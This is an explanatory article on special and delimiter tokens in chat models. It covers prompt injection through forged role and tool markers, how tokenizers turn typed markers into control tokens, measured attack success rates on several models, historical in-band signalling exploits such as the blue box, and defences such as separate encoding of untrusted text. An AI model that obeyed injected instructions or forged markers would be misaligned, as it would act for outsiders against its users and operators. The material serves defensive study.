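# Structural and delimiter tokens in language models as sites of hidden computation and targets of injection

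## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A structural token is a unit of a language model's input that marks the form of a text and carries none of its content. It can mark where a text starts, where one speaker's turn ends, or who is speaking. Developers also call these special tokens or control tokens. Language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. An assistant receives its maker's instructions, the user's questions, its own earlier replies and the contents of any web page it has opened as one long sequence, which structural tokens divide into parts.

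Researchers ask two questions about these tokens. The first is whether a model can mistake content for control, since the markers are in the same sequence as the text they separate. Someone who writes a web page should not be able to give orders to a visitor's assistant. The second is whether markers and other tokens with almost no meaning, which receive a great deal of the model's attention, are used for computation that changes the answer but isn't visible in the transcript.

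### Tokens, ids and embeddings

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. The tokenizer then looks up each token in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and passes the model the token's number, or id. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats until the list is long enough. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization" splitting into "token" and "ization", and states that an English token covers about three or four characters.

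Qwen's *Tokenization note* describes a vocabulary of 151,646 entries, of which 151,643 come from byte pair encoding. The other three are structural tokens, which close a document, open a turn and close a turn. They are reserved, meaning that each has its own entry and therefore its own id. The note says that "in theory" such tokens never occur in the input text and appear only after processing. How far practice departs from this depends on the tokenizer's settings.

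An id is only a label, so tokens 17 and 18 are no closer in meaning than tokens 17 and 90,000. The model therefore starts with another lookup, which replaces each id with an embedding vector, a row of usually thousands of learned numbers. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors. Reserved tokens have vectors too. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that the vector of a chat model's turn marker appears at every genuine boundary between turns during the later stages of training. The model learns what the marker means from these appearances.

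### Chat templates

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned to continue any text. Its makers then train it further on conversations written out as text. Both the base model and the chat model work by continuing a sequence of tokens, which Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls the critical insight.

The application around the model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (such as system, user, assistant or tool) and content. A chat template is a fixed pattern that turns this list into one string. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows the popular ChatML template as a three-line loop. For each message, the loop writes an opening marker, the role name, a line break, the content and a closing marker. It inserts the content without inspecting or changing it.

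Templates differ between models, even between chat models built from the same base. Hugging Face gives the example of two models that different teams built from Mistral-7B, one of which encloses the user's words in a pair of instruction markers while the other labels each speaker separately. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template usually also adds the marker that opens the assistant's reply, with no content after it. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

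Tools fit into the same scheme. A tool is a program, such as a search engine or a calculator, that the model can ask to use. As Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains, the model cannot run anything itself. It writes a request in an agreed format and stops. The application runs the program, appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model again on the longer sequence.

### One exchange worked by hand

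OpenAI (2025) documents a template called harmony for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The example below follows harmony but leaves out some labels and the model's written reasoning. The application holds three messages. The first has the role user and the content "Weather in Paris?". The second has the role assistant and calls a tool named weather with the input "Paris". The third comes from the tool and contains "20 and sunny".

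In the rendered string, each word in capitals stands for one reserved token:

> START user MESSAGE Weather in Paris? END START assistant to=weather MESSAGE Paris CALL START weather to=assistant MESSAGE 20 and sunny END START assistant

The tokenizer turns this into a numbered list. The cuts in the ordinary text are made by hand here, and a real tokenizer might place one or two of them differently:

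> 1 START · 2 user · 3 MESSAGE · 4 Weather · 5 in · 6 Paris · 7 ? · 8 END · 9 START · 10 assistant · 11 to · 12 = · 13 weather · 14 MESSAGE · 15 Paris · 16 CALL · 17 START · 18 weather · 19 to · 20 = · 21 assistant · 22 MESSAGE · 23 20 · 24 and · 25 sunny · 26 END · 27 START · 28 assistant

| Reserved token | Id | Positions | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 200006 | 1, 9, 17, 27 | opens a message; the role comes next |
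| MESSAGE | 200008 | 3, 14, 22 | ends the header and begins the content |
| END | 200007 | 8, 26 | closes a finished message |
| CALL | 200012 | 16 | closes a request for a tool |

Eight of the 28 tokens are message content. Ten are reserved, and the other ten are ordinary words and symbols whose position makes them part of the structure. "Weather" is part of a question at position 4 but names the source of a message at position 18. The marker for the user role is a reserved token followed by the ordinary word "user". Other designs give a role its own reserved token. GLM-4.5, one of the models that Zhan and colleagues tested, does this for the system role.

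The model receives only the token ids. OpenAI's guide lists the 36 ids for a reply to the question of what 2 + 2 is. The seven ids above 200,000 are the reserved tokens. The digit 2 appears four times, each time as 17, and the word "assistant" is 173781.

### What the model does with the stream

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps one vector for every position in the sequence and passes them all through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each vector starts as the embedding of the token at its position. Each layer adds information from other positions and the output of a small network that works on that position alone. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the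 software uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

Attention does the fetching. At each layer the model derives three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position, using learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query stands for what the position is looking for, and the key for what it offers to others. To find how much one position takes from the rest, the model multiplies its query with each key and computes

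weights = softmax(q·k/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Without the division by √d, longer vectors would give larger products, and nearly all the weight would land on one position. Softmax raises the number e to each score and divides by the total. Suppose that position 3 in the example has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for positions 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, their total is 11.11, and the weights come out at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The position then receives the values of those three positions, mixed in these proportions. A layer runs many such lookups side by side, each with its own matrices, and engineers call each one a head.

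A head's attention weights at each position always sum to one, so the head must assign weight even when no earlier token is relevant. That weight often goes to the first token or to a delimiter.

Position 3 had only three scores to compute because chat models are causal, meaning each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Position 1 can attend only to itself, with a weight of one. This matters for security because the tool result at positions 23 to 25 in the example cannot alter the vectors of the user's question, which the model computed without it. But the reply begins after position 28, so every word of it can draw on both the tool result and the question.

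Because attention is causal, later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier positions, so the server computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. For each new token, it computes one query, key and value per head and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. An early marker's keys and values therefore stay available, unchanged, for as long as the conversation remains in the cache.

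The question about empty tokens arises because identical tokens can come to hold different information. The two END tokens in the example enter the network with the same embedding. By the middle layers their vectors can differ considerably, because attention has added information from a question about Paris to the first, and from both that question and a forecast to the second. Later positions can retrieve this information through the cache, but it doesn't appear in the transcript, where both tokens look the same.

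### The authority of each role

Roles record who wrote a message and can also determine how much authority its instructions have. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come first, and nobody in a conversation can override them. Next come system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then messages from the developer who built the application, then the user's messages, and finally default guidelines, which context can override. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some, as when a user asks the assistant to carry out the steps in a file. OpenAI revised the spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not affect this ranking.

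Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) similarly names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Their ranking is looser than OpenAI's, and users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove. Claude should treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results only as information. If a user shares an email that contains a request, Claude should note the request but act on what the user wants. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, so this approach depends heavily on the model identifying roles correctly.

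Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a stretch of text with its own markers. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the marker signals that the text is the model's own reasoning and that the model should trust it and act on its conclusions. Text that passed for reasoning would therefore gain considerable influence, whatever its official rank.

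Templates do not always separate these ranks. In harmony, a tool result has its own role, but Qwen's template places it inside a user turn, between tags that label it as a tool response. OpenAI also defines the user role as covering both what end users type and "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Text that should have no authority can therefore appear inside a turn that has some, marked off only by a tag or a pair of quotation marks. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the spec.

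### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by the programmer Simon Willison (September 2022), describes an early case. Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and write something silly. GPT-3 followed the passage's instruction. Goodside then added to the request a warning that the text might contain such tricks, and tried more elaborate versions.

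An injection is direct when the untrusted text comes from the user, who tries to override instructions from the developer or the model's maker. Ye and colleagues count an attempt to talk a model out of its rules as injection only if the text impersonates a role with more privilege than its author has. An injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. Its author may never see the conversation, and the affected user has usually done nothing unusual. In the worked example, an indirect injection would sit at positions 23 to 25, replacing the forecast or appearing alongside it. It might be a plain sentence that reads like a user's request. It might also contain a forged marker, which is text that imitates the end of the tool message and the start of a more trusted one.

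In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes prompt injection to the design of language models, which only predict the next token and make no distinction between data and instructions. This is correct as a description of the arithmetic, since the attention formula is the same at every position and has no term for who wrote a token. Training can still teach a model to respond differently to text between different markers, and the makers of chat models rely on that. But this learned boundary is stronger in some models than in others, and the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

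## What telephone and software systems learned from mixing control with content

In-band signalling sends control signals through the same channel as the content they govern. Chat models are a recent example. One of the best-documented earlier examples is the American long-distance telephone network, whose switches acted on certain tones no matter who played them. The telephone companies took more than twenty years to fix this vulnerability. Programmers had the same problem with modems, databases and email, and their remedies give some idea of what might work for a language model.

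### The 2600 hertz tone

A trunk is a line between two telephone exchanges. Once exchanges began to connect long-distance calls without an operator, the equipment at each end of a trunk needed a signal showing whether the other end was using it. On short lines this signal could be a direct current, but long trunks often had no path for one. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes the audible tone that Bell's engineers used instead. The newer of their two systems used 2,600 hertz (cycles per second), within the range of the voice. Each end sent the tone while the trunk was idle and stopped when a call began, so callers did not have to talk over it. The tone used the existing voice path and needed no extra equipment along the line.

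Speech also contains some energy at 2,600 hertz, so a voice could accidentally imitate the signal. The main protection was "guard action", in which the receiver used sound at other frequencies to oppose the signal, so that it responded only when the tone stood out. In one series of observations on trunks from New York, Weaver and Newell report that receivers responded 69 times to something other than a real signal. Speech caused 48 of these errors, mostly through the long e in words like "feet". Circuit faults caused ten, and an adult whistling caused two. These errors were accidental. Guard action does little against a deliberate whistle at the right pitch, because the whistle puts nearly all its energy into one frequency.

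The tool for exploiting this was the blue box, a device with about a dozen buttons that played the network's own tones. A call with one went as follows:

1. The caller dialled a toll-free number. The local exchange recorded the number and passed the call to a long-distance switch, which chose an idle trunk and stopped sending the tone on it. The call began to ring at the far end.
2. The caller played 2,600 hertz into the mouthpiece. The far switch treated this as a hang-up and dropped the call to the toll-free number. The caller's own exchange kept its connection open, because it monitored the current in the caller's line, and the phone was still off the hook.
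3. The caller stopped the tone. To the far switch, this meant that another exchange was starting a new call on the trunk, so it prepared to receive a number.
4. The caller played a signal for the start of a number, then the digits, then a signal for the end. Each was a pair of tones from a set of six, which allows 15 pairs: ten for the digits and five for control.
5. The far switch connected the new call, as it would have done for any exchange.

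The Stacks Reader's *The Blue Box Is Introduced* reprints an account of a demonstration that the journalist Ron Rosenbaum witnessed. The ringing stopped, the line gave a hiccup and a buzz, and then there was only soft white noise.

The second call went unbilled because the caller's exchange had recorded a toll-free call and treated everything afterwards as part of it. The far switch handled the digits as if they came from an exchange that would bill for the call. According to an FBI agent's affidavit quoted in the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. James A. Harvey* (1976), the company's records show only the free call.

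Those records did include the length of the call. In July 1974 a computer analysis of long toll-free calls led Southwestern Bell to James Harvey's number in Little Rock, and the company attached a recorder to the line. FBI agents searched Harvey's house and found cassette tapes of the tones, but no box with buttons. The court accepted the tapes as the device named in the search warrant because they did the same job.

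The digit tones required some precision. In 1971 Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs disconnected a call with a 2,600 hertz tone, but the digit tones they had taped had no effect. According to Salon (2013), Wozniak concluded that their tone generator wasn't good enough.

### A separate channel for the signals

*Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971) quotes a maker of blue boxes who predicted that a real fix would take "a few billion dollars and twenty years". In the meantime, the telephone companies relied on detection and prosecution. *Fun with Dick and Jane* (Gum and Oxford, c. 1978), an AT&T magazine article, reports 160 arrests and 144 convictions in 1976. It puts provable losses from such devices at a million dollars a year and suggests the true figure may be many times higher.

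Each case took a lot of work. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony about a Las Vegas company that gave the FBI about 32 suspect numbers over six months in 1973. Five cases led to indictments. The method depended on agents reaching a house within minutes of a call, and the FBI agent in charge thought this would be almost impossible in a large city.

Telephone companies solved the problem with common-channel signalling, in which a data link between two switches carries the signals for many trunks and callers have no access to it. The idea was older than the 2,600 hertz tone. *History and Description of a New Signaling System* (Dahlbom and Ryan, 1978) traces it to a 1922 trial between New York and Philadelphia, where each telegraph circuit carried the signals for 30 trunks. That system ran through the 1940s, but its mechanical parts were expensive to maintain and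 few routes had enough trunks to justify the cost. Bell's engineers therefore knew how to keep the signals separate from the calls, but chose to mix them because it was cheaper.

Bell's modern version of common channel signalling began in May 1976 with a link between Madison and Chicago. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, explain why Bell wanted to replace signalling tones. Tones were slow, so a call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect. They could carry little information beyond the number, and they required costly equipment at both ends of every voice channel. The paper's long list of problems also briefly mentions that tones were "susceptible to fraud". Engineers had recognised these problems for years, but tones suited the old electromechanical switches, in which Bell had invested heavily. Electronic switches weakened the case for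 keeping tones, and much of the security gain was a by-product of making the network faster.

The international committee for telephone standards defined the successor, Signalling System No. 7, in 1980. According to *Voice Networking*, Bell Atlantic began installing it in 1988. A caller's tones could not affect routing between exchanges that used it. Some international circuits kept an older in-band system, and blue boxes still worked on them for several more years.

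Signalling System No. 7 separated control from calls, but it had no way to authenticate the sender of a message. Its designers expected only a small group of trusted telephone companies to connect. Mobile roaming and the opening of telephone markets later gave access to hundreds of companies. When a phone travels abroad, the foreign network tells the home network where to send its calls and texts, and home networks generally accepted these messages without checking them. In December 2014 the German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl showed separately that someone with access to the signalling network could track phones and intercept calls. In 2017 Telefónica's German company confirmed that attackers had used a foreign operator's access to redirect text messages containing codes for customers' bank accounts. Operators now use firewalls on their signalling links to reject implausible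 messages.

### Modems, databases and email

A modem lets a computer send data over a telephone line. The Hayes Smartmodem of 1981 received both data and commands, such as dial and hang up, through the same cable. During a call it passed everything on as data until it received an escape sequence of three plus signs, which switched it to reading commands. Since a file might also contain three plus signs, Hayes required about a second of silence, called a guard time, before and after the sequence, because such pauses are rare while a file is being sent.

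Hayes patented the guard time, and some rivals left it out of their modems to avoid paying for a licence. In the late 1990s pranksters exploited those modems by sending dial-up users a network test message that contained the escape sequence and a command to hang up. The user's computer automatically sent the message back, and the modem executed the command as the reply passed through it.

SQL is a language for querying databases. A query combines keywords with values, and quotation marks show where a text value begins and ends. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency response team, uses the example of a search for a restaurant. A program can paste the visitor's text into the query or leave a placeholder for it:

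```
Concatenated:   "SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
Parameterised:  "SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = ?"  with name sent separately
```

If a visitor searches for Fred's Pizza, the apostrophe ends the value early in the concatenated version, and the database tries to interpret the rest as SQL. This gives an honest visitor an error, but an attacker can write the rest so that it forms a valid command, which is SQL injection. Programmers can escape the apostrophe by adding a character that marks it as part of the value, but they must do this wherever outside text enters a query. In the parameterised version, the database parses the query first and can then use the name only as a value to compare. Placeholders generally cannot stand for table or column names, so a program that takes those from a visitor still has to check them against a list of allowed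 names.

Mail servers use a protocol called SMTP, which marks the end of a message with a line containing only a full stop. When a line of the message begins with a full stop, the sending server adds a second one and the receiving server removes it. This works only if both servers agree on where a line ends. The standard ends a line with a carriage return followed by a line feed, but some servers also accepted a line feed alone.

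In December 2023 Timo Longin of the security firm SEC Consult described an attack called SMTP smuggling, which exploits mail servers' disagreement about where a message ends. The attacker puts a non-standard ending in the middle of a message. The first server passes it on as ordinary text, but the second treats it as the end of the message and reads what follows as new commands, which can include another message with a forged sender. The forged message may pass a common check on the sender's domain because it comes from that domain's mail server. Microsoft and the mail provider GMX fixed their outgoing servers, and the developers of several widely used mail programs added stricter rules for line endings.

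### How the remedies fared

Secrecy did little to protect the telephone system's control tones. Breen and Dahlbom (1960) had published the digit tones in Bell's own technical journal, in *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching*. The blue-box maker whom Rosenbaum interviewed had found the frequencies in a journal at an engineering library and said that the first working box took about twelve hours. The maker added that Bell had since withdrawn the issue from libraries, but by then a blind enthusiast had the frequencies on a talking book. A signal that thousands of machines must recognise is hard to keep secret. The makers of open-weight chat models publish the role markers with the models.

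Escaping works when a program applies it everywhere and the receiving system follows the same rules. Filters, which look for suspicious content, are less reliable. CERT.at calls firewalls that block input resembling SQL a "band-aid or second line of defence". A filter can miss an attack whenever it interprets the input differently from the system behind it. The recorder on Harvey's line had this weakness. It detected the 2,600 hertz tone but failed to print the digits that followed, apparently because they were of poor quality, although the switches accepted them and connected the calls. Tokenizer filters that stop typed text from becoming a reserved token can fail in the same way.

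Another remedy is to tag data by type and check the tag before using the data. A computer's memory stores data and instructions in the same form, so an attacker who sends too much data to a badly written program may get the processor to run some of it as instructions. Operating systems can mark areas of memory as non-executable, and the processor then refuses to run anything stored there. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of the program's own instructions, which are already marked as executable. Source labels inside a language model are also tags, but the model's response to them depends on its training.

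Sending control and content through separate channels has worked best of these remedies. It stopped callers from controlling long-distance switches, and it keeps values from ever reaching the SQL parser. But as Signaling System No. 7 shows, a separate channel still needs a check on who is sending.

### How far the comparison holds for language models

Bruce Schneier argues in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that prompt injection, like the telephone exploit, is possible because data and commands share a path. Defenders can block an individual attack once they know about it, but the number of possible attacks is unlimited. Schneier thinks the telephone companies' cure is not available here. People use language models because the input changes what the model does, so developers can't simply move the influential text to another channel. He therefore expects piecemeal defences, and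 recommends narrower systems where they are enough. For example, a traffic camera can use a model that only reads license plates, so a written sign could not make it ignore a car. He allows that a researcher may one day find a way to separate the paths.

Schneier writes that language models "self-modify" based on their input, but a prompt changes only the vectors that the model computes, not its learned weights. His essay also credits No. 7 with separating control from content, but Bell had begun that separation in 1976 with an earlier system. Telephone companies had commercial reasons to pay for the change, because separate signalling made calls faster and allowed new services. A language model that keeps instructions strictly apart from data may instead become less useful, which further weakens the parallel.

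CERT.at finds that few of the software remedies carry over to language models, and it knows of no equivalent to a parameterised query. A filter would have to recognise instructions, and since almost any English sentence can be one, the filter would need to be a language model too. CERT.at compares the problem to an incident in which a chief executive forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary thought the note meant to do what the email asked.

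*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's NCSC article of 8 December 2025, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. A database parses a query with a fixed grammar and never parses a parameterised value as a command. A language model has no such parser, and in David C's view labels and training can only overlay the distinction between instructions and data.

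David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. In the original case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler could write to a protected directory, and a user had it overwrite the billing records there by naming that file as the output file. Programmers can fix such a program by making it use the permissions of whoever made the request. With a language model, the request may be a hidden instruction in a job applicant's CV to approve the application, and the model may not recognise that the applicant wrote it. David C therefore advises developers to limit the damage such attacks can do, and warns that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too great.

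This objection is convincing for ordinary language. The telephone network had one hang-up tone and 15 tone pairs for digits and control signals, and SQL has a published grammar, so engineers could specify exactly what counted as control. Nobody can list every sentence that a model might take as an instruction. Structural tokens are different, because a model has a short, known list of reserved tokens and an ordinary program puts them into the input. That program can keep outsiders from inserting them, much as a parameterised query keeps values out of the parser. But the model may still follow a plain sentence between genuine markers.

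Several lessons from the older systems still apply, mainly because they concern the software around the model. SMTP smuggling shows why the application, its filters and the tokenizer should agree on where each message ends. The lesson from the abuse of Signalling System No. 7 applies to any scheme that labels text by source. If the application labels a stranger's email as the user's own words, later components will rely on a false label. Monitoring also helps if the attacker can't alter the records. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually need several attempts before an injection works.

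Another approach is to keep control signals in-band but give them no more authority than the person who sends them, which reduces the harm they can do. Touch-tone dialling still sends control signals through the voice channel to the local exchange, but callers can use them only to request ordinary services, which the exchange bills for. The NCSC article takes a similar rule for language models from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes text from someone should have only that person's privileges while it does so. While reading email from a stranger, an assistant could then use only the tools its owner would let that stranger use.

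## How typed text becomes a control token

In many systems, anyone whose text reaches the model can add a reserved token to its input by typing the characters that stand for it. The tokenizer converts those characters before the model runs, so the operator can prevent this without retraining the model.

### From message to ids

Suppose an application uses Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to summarise web pages, and one page is a tutorial that quotes the 13 characters of the model's assistant marker. The chat template pastes the page between genuine markers. The quoted marker is now identical to a genuine assistant marker, and the resulting string contains no record of which markers came from the page. The same happens when the page arrives as a tool result.

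Next, the tokenizer searches the string for the text of each reserved token. It cuts the string at each match and assigns that token's id. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page for its Tokenizers library describes how the remaining text is processed. A normalizer standardises the characters, a pre-tokenizer cuts the text into words, and an algorithm such as byte pair encoding splits the words into subwords. Reserved tokens stay whole because they never reach the splitting step.

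Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows that Phi-3-mini's tokenizer can encode the typed assistant marker in two ways. By default, it produces the single id 32001. Without special-token matching, it produces six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. Both versions decode to the same text, so a reader can't tell from a text-only log which one the model received.

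In an August 2024 note, Willison relayed a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared turning typed markers into control tokens to SQL injection. Karpathy granted that it looks convenient, since a developer can write a whole conversation as one string, markers included, and tokenize it in one call. Willison hoped that Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates would handle the problem, but wanted confirmation. A template that produces a plain string can't solve it, because the tokenizer can't distinguish the markers the template added from those a user typed.

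Zhan and colleagues put six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results in version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used inference engine (the software that runs a model and answers requests to it). All six reached the model as reserved tokens from both user messages and tool results.

### Settings that change the matching

Since August 2023, Hugging Face's Transformers library has had an option, split_special_tokens, that makes the tokenizer split the text of special tokens like any other text. The library's *Tokenizer* page lists it as off by default. The option applies to everything in a call, so an application has to tokenize untrusted text separately to avoid breaking up its own markers. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues put the share of open-source models that use this protection at about zero. They also report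 in their slides that inference engines fail to start with the option on.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a safer default. Its source code, in a copy hosted by GeneNetwork, includes a warning that special tokens can be used to trick a model. Its main encoding function therefore raises an error if the text contains a special token, unless the developer has explicitly allowed that token. Developers can turn off the error with the disallowed_special setting, and the function then encodes the token's characters as ordinary text. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, turns off the error in this way.

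| Setting | What the text of a reserved token becomes |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, default | the reserved token |
| Hugging Face, split_special_tokens on | ordinary tokens, but only if the configuration declares the token special |
| tiktoken, default | an error |
| tiktoken, disallowed_special empty | ordinary tokens |
| tiktoken, allowed_special set to "all" | the reserved token |

Rejecting text that contains chat markers can block legitimate work. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, krzysztop described a repository for learning about language models. Its files naturally contained chat markers, so the tool refused to read the files. The reply explained that the refusal was a deliberate guard against prompt injection. Encoding the markers as ordinary text would have let the model read the files without giving it any reserved tokens.

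### Tokens that the Hugging Face option misses

Hugging Face tokenizers let developers add tokens to the vocabulary with or without a flag that declares them special. The tokenizer matches both kinds as whole units, but the split_special_tokens setting affects only those with the flag. Hugging Face's code documentation, in another copy on GeneNetwork, gives the flag a different purpose, which is to set whether the tokenizer skips the token when turning ids back into text. Many developers leave the markers around a tool call unflagged, probably because applications usually need them in the model's output.

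In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues measured how common this is. They went through the text-generation models on the Hugging Face Hub, a site where developers share models, in order of downloads, and kept the first 400 that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loads without custom code. For each model, they encoded the text of every added token with the option on and off, and noted which tokens stayed whole both times. They then put each token's text into a message and rendered the conversation to check that someone writing the message could insert the token.

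The 400 models used 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option left at least one tool-protocol token intact. These tokens include the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's written reasoning. The affected configurations had between 1 and 19 such tokens, with a median of four. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had ten and Qwen3 had six, while Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models had none. Four models also had an exposed role marker.

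The count is a lower bound because it leaves out tokens that the template adds to every prompt, and an attacker could insert extra copies of those. It covers published configurations, so it is weak evidence of how many running services are vulnerable. An operator who leaves the option off has a bigger problem, since the tokenizer then converts the text of every reserved token. The census matters most to operators who have turned the option on and believe it covers everything. Forged tool markers affect models, though less than a forged system message does.

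### Encoding untrusted text separately

Zhan and colleagues propose a source-aware encoder, which tokenizes the trusted and untrusted parts of a prompt separately. It uses the normal tokenizer for trusted parts and a copy without the matching step for untrusted parts, so a typed marker in untrusted text becomes ordinary subwords whether or not it has the special flag. The encoder needs no training and loses no characters.

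Two simpler fixes fail without an error message. The first, turning on split_special_tokens for the untrusted text, misses the unflagged tokens. The second skips the matching step by sending the text straight to the byte pair encoding algorithm, but this also skips the normalizer and the pre-tokenizer, so the output loses leading spaces and some accents, and an emoji produces no tokens. A developer could easily overlook these losses because the marker strings used for testing contain only plain characters and come out correctly.

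Even without the matching step, byte pair encoding might still produce five of the tool markers in Moonshot's Kimi-K2, because they belong to the base vocabulary. For such tokenizers, Zhan and colleagues divide the text into as few tokens as possible without using a reserved one. This is always possible because the vocabulary includes a token for every byte.

The encoder seems to do almost no harm in normal use. Zhan and colleagues ran it on 562 harmless tool results from two test suites for AI agents, and with three models' tokenizers it produced the same tokens as the standard method. On 57 user tasks without an attack, agents succeeded 69.0% of the time with the encoder and 64.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was too small to detect a loss of a few points, but if the tokens are the same there is little reason to expect one. Text that quotes a marker gets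 different tokens, but the model can still read it.

To use the encoder, the software must track which parts of the prompt are untrusted. The template engine in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, can do this. It flags text that comes from the input and produces a list of flagged and unflagged pieces instead of one string, so the server can search some pieces for reserved tokens and not others. But when a template uses a join operation on several pieces, the result keeps the flag only if all of them had it, so joining outside text to the template's own words could remove the flag. Templates that build a marker from a message's role name also stop working, because the engine treats the name as input.

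Mistral AI's mistral-common library converts messages directly to tokens without first joining them into a single string, according to the company's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* lists resistance to prompt injection among the reasons for having such tokens. vLLM has a separate tokenizer class for Mistral models that passes conversations to this library, and a comment in the code warns developers never to use the class's plain encoding function for chat. Of the designs in use, Mistral's is the closest to a parameterised query, because the software can add the markers as ids without having to look for them in the text. The result that Zhan and colleagues obtained with six markers may therefore not apply to Mistral's models.

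### HTML escaping in prompt templates

Some applications alter untrusted text earlier, when they fill in a prompt. Developers sometimes write prompts in Handlebars, a template language for web pages. Handlebars escapes text inserted in a double-brace slot by replacing certain characters with HTML codes, but leaves text in a triple-brace slot unchanged. On a web page, escaping stops a visitor's text from becoming part of the page's code. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether escaping also stops forged role markers.

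HTML escaping rewrites angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs. It leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs alone, because they have no special meaning in HTML. Whether a marker survives therefore depends on its spelling:

| Marker format | Main characters | Markers that survive escaping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatML | angle brackets | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3 | angle brackets | 0 of 3 |
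| XML tags | angle brackets | 0 of 4 |
| Llama 2 | angle and square brackets | 2 of 6 |
| Speaker names | colon | 2 of 2 |
| Markdown headings | hash signs | 2 of 2 |

Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials with four models. The 16 scenarios included summarising documents and answering support tickets. Each attack used one of the six formats, or an instruction without markers, to try to make the model reveal a secret or print a code word instead of doing its task. Rashidi tried every combination with both kinds of slot, ran everything three times, and included trials without an attack.

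On GPT-4o mini, escaping lowered the success rate of the code-word attack from 68% to 54%. The drop came almost entirely from formats that escaping alters. Attacks with Llama 3 markers fell from 56% to 12%, those with Llama 2 markers from 33% to 0%, and those with XML tags from 94% to 75%. Attacks with speaker names stayed at 100%, and those with Markdown headings at 88%. Escaping had a smaller effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97% to 91%) and GPT-4.1 mini (96% to 94%), which followed nearly every injected instruction with or without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack. Escaping made no statistically significant difference to the secret-revealing attack on any model.

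The rates for single formats are imprecise, since each comes from 16 scenarios repeated three times, but the attack clearly worked without markers. In trials without escaping, GPT-4o mini followed the bare instruction 88% of the time, more often than it followed instructions with Llama 3 or ChatML markers.

Rashidi sent each prompt to a commercial service as a single user message, so the markers stayed ordinary text and the study measured only the effect of their appearance. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on servers that convert typed markers into reserved tokens. That is plausible for markers with angle brackets, which no longer match the reserved tokens after escaping, but markers with square brackets would still be converted. Escaping also changes every angle bracket in a document, including those in code the user wants the model to read. The source-aware encoder avoids both problems.

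### Crashes from typed placeholders

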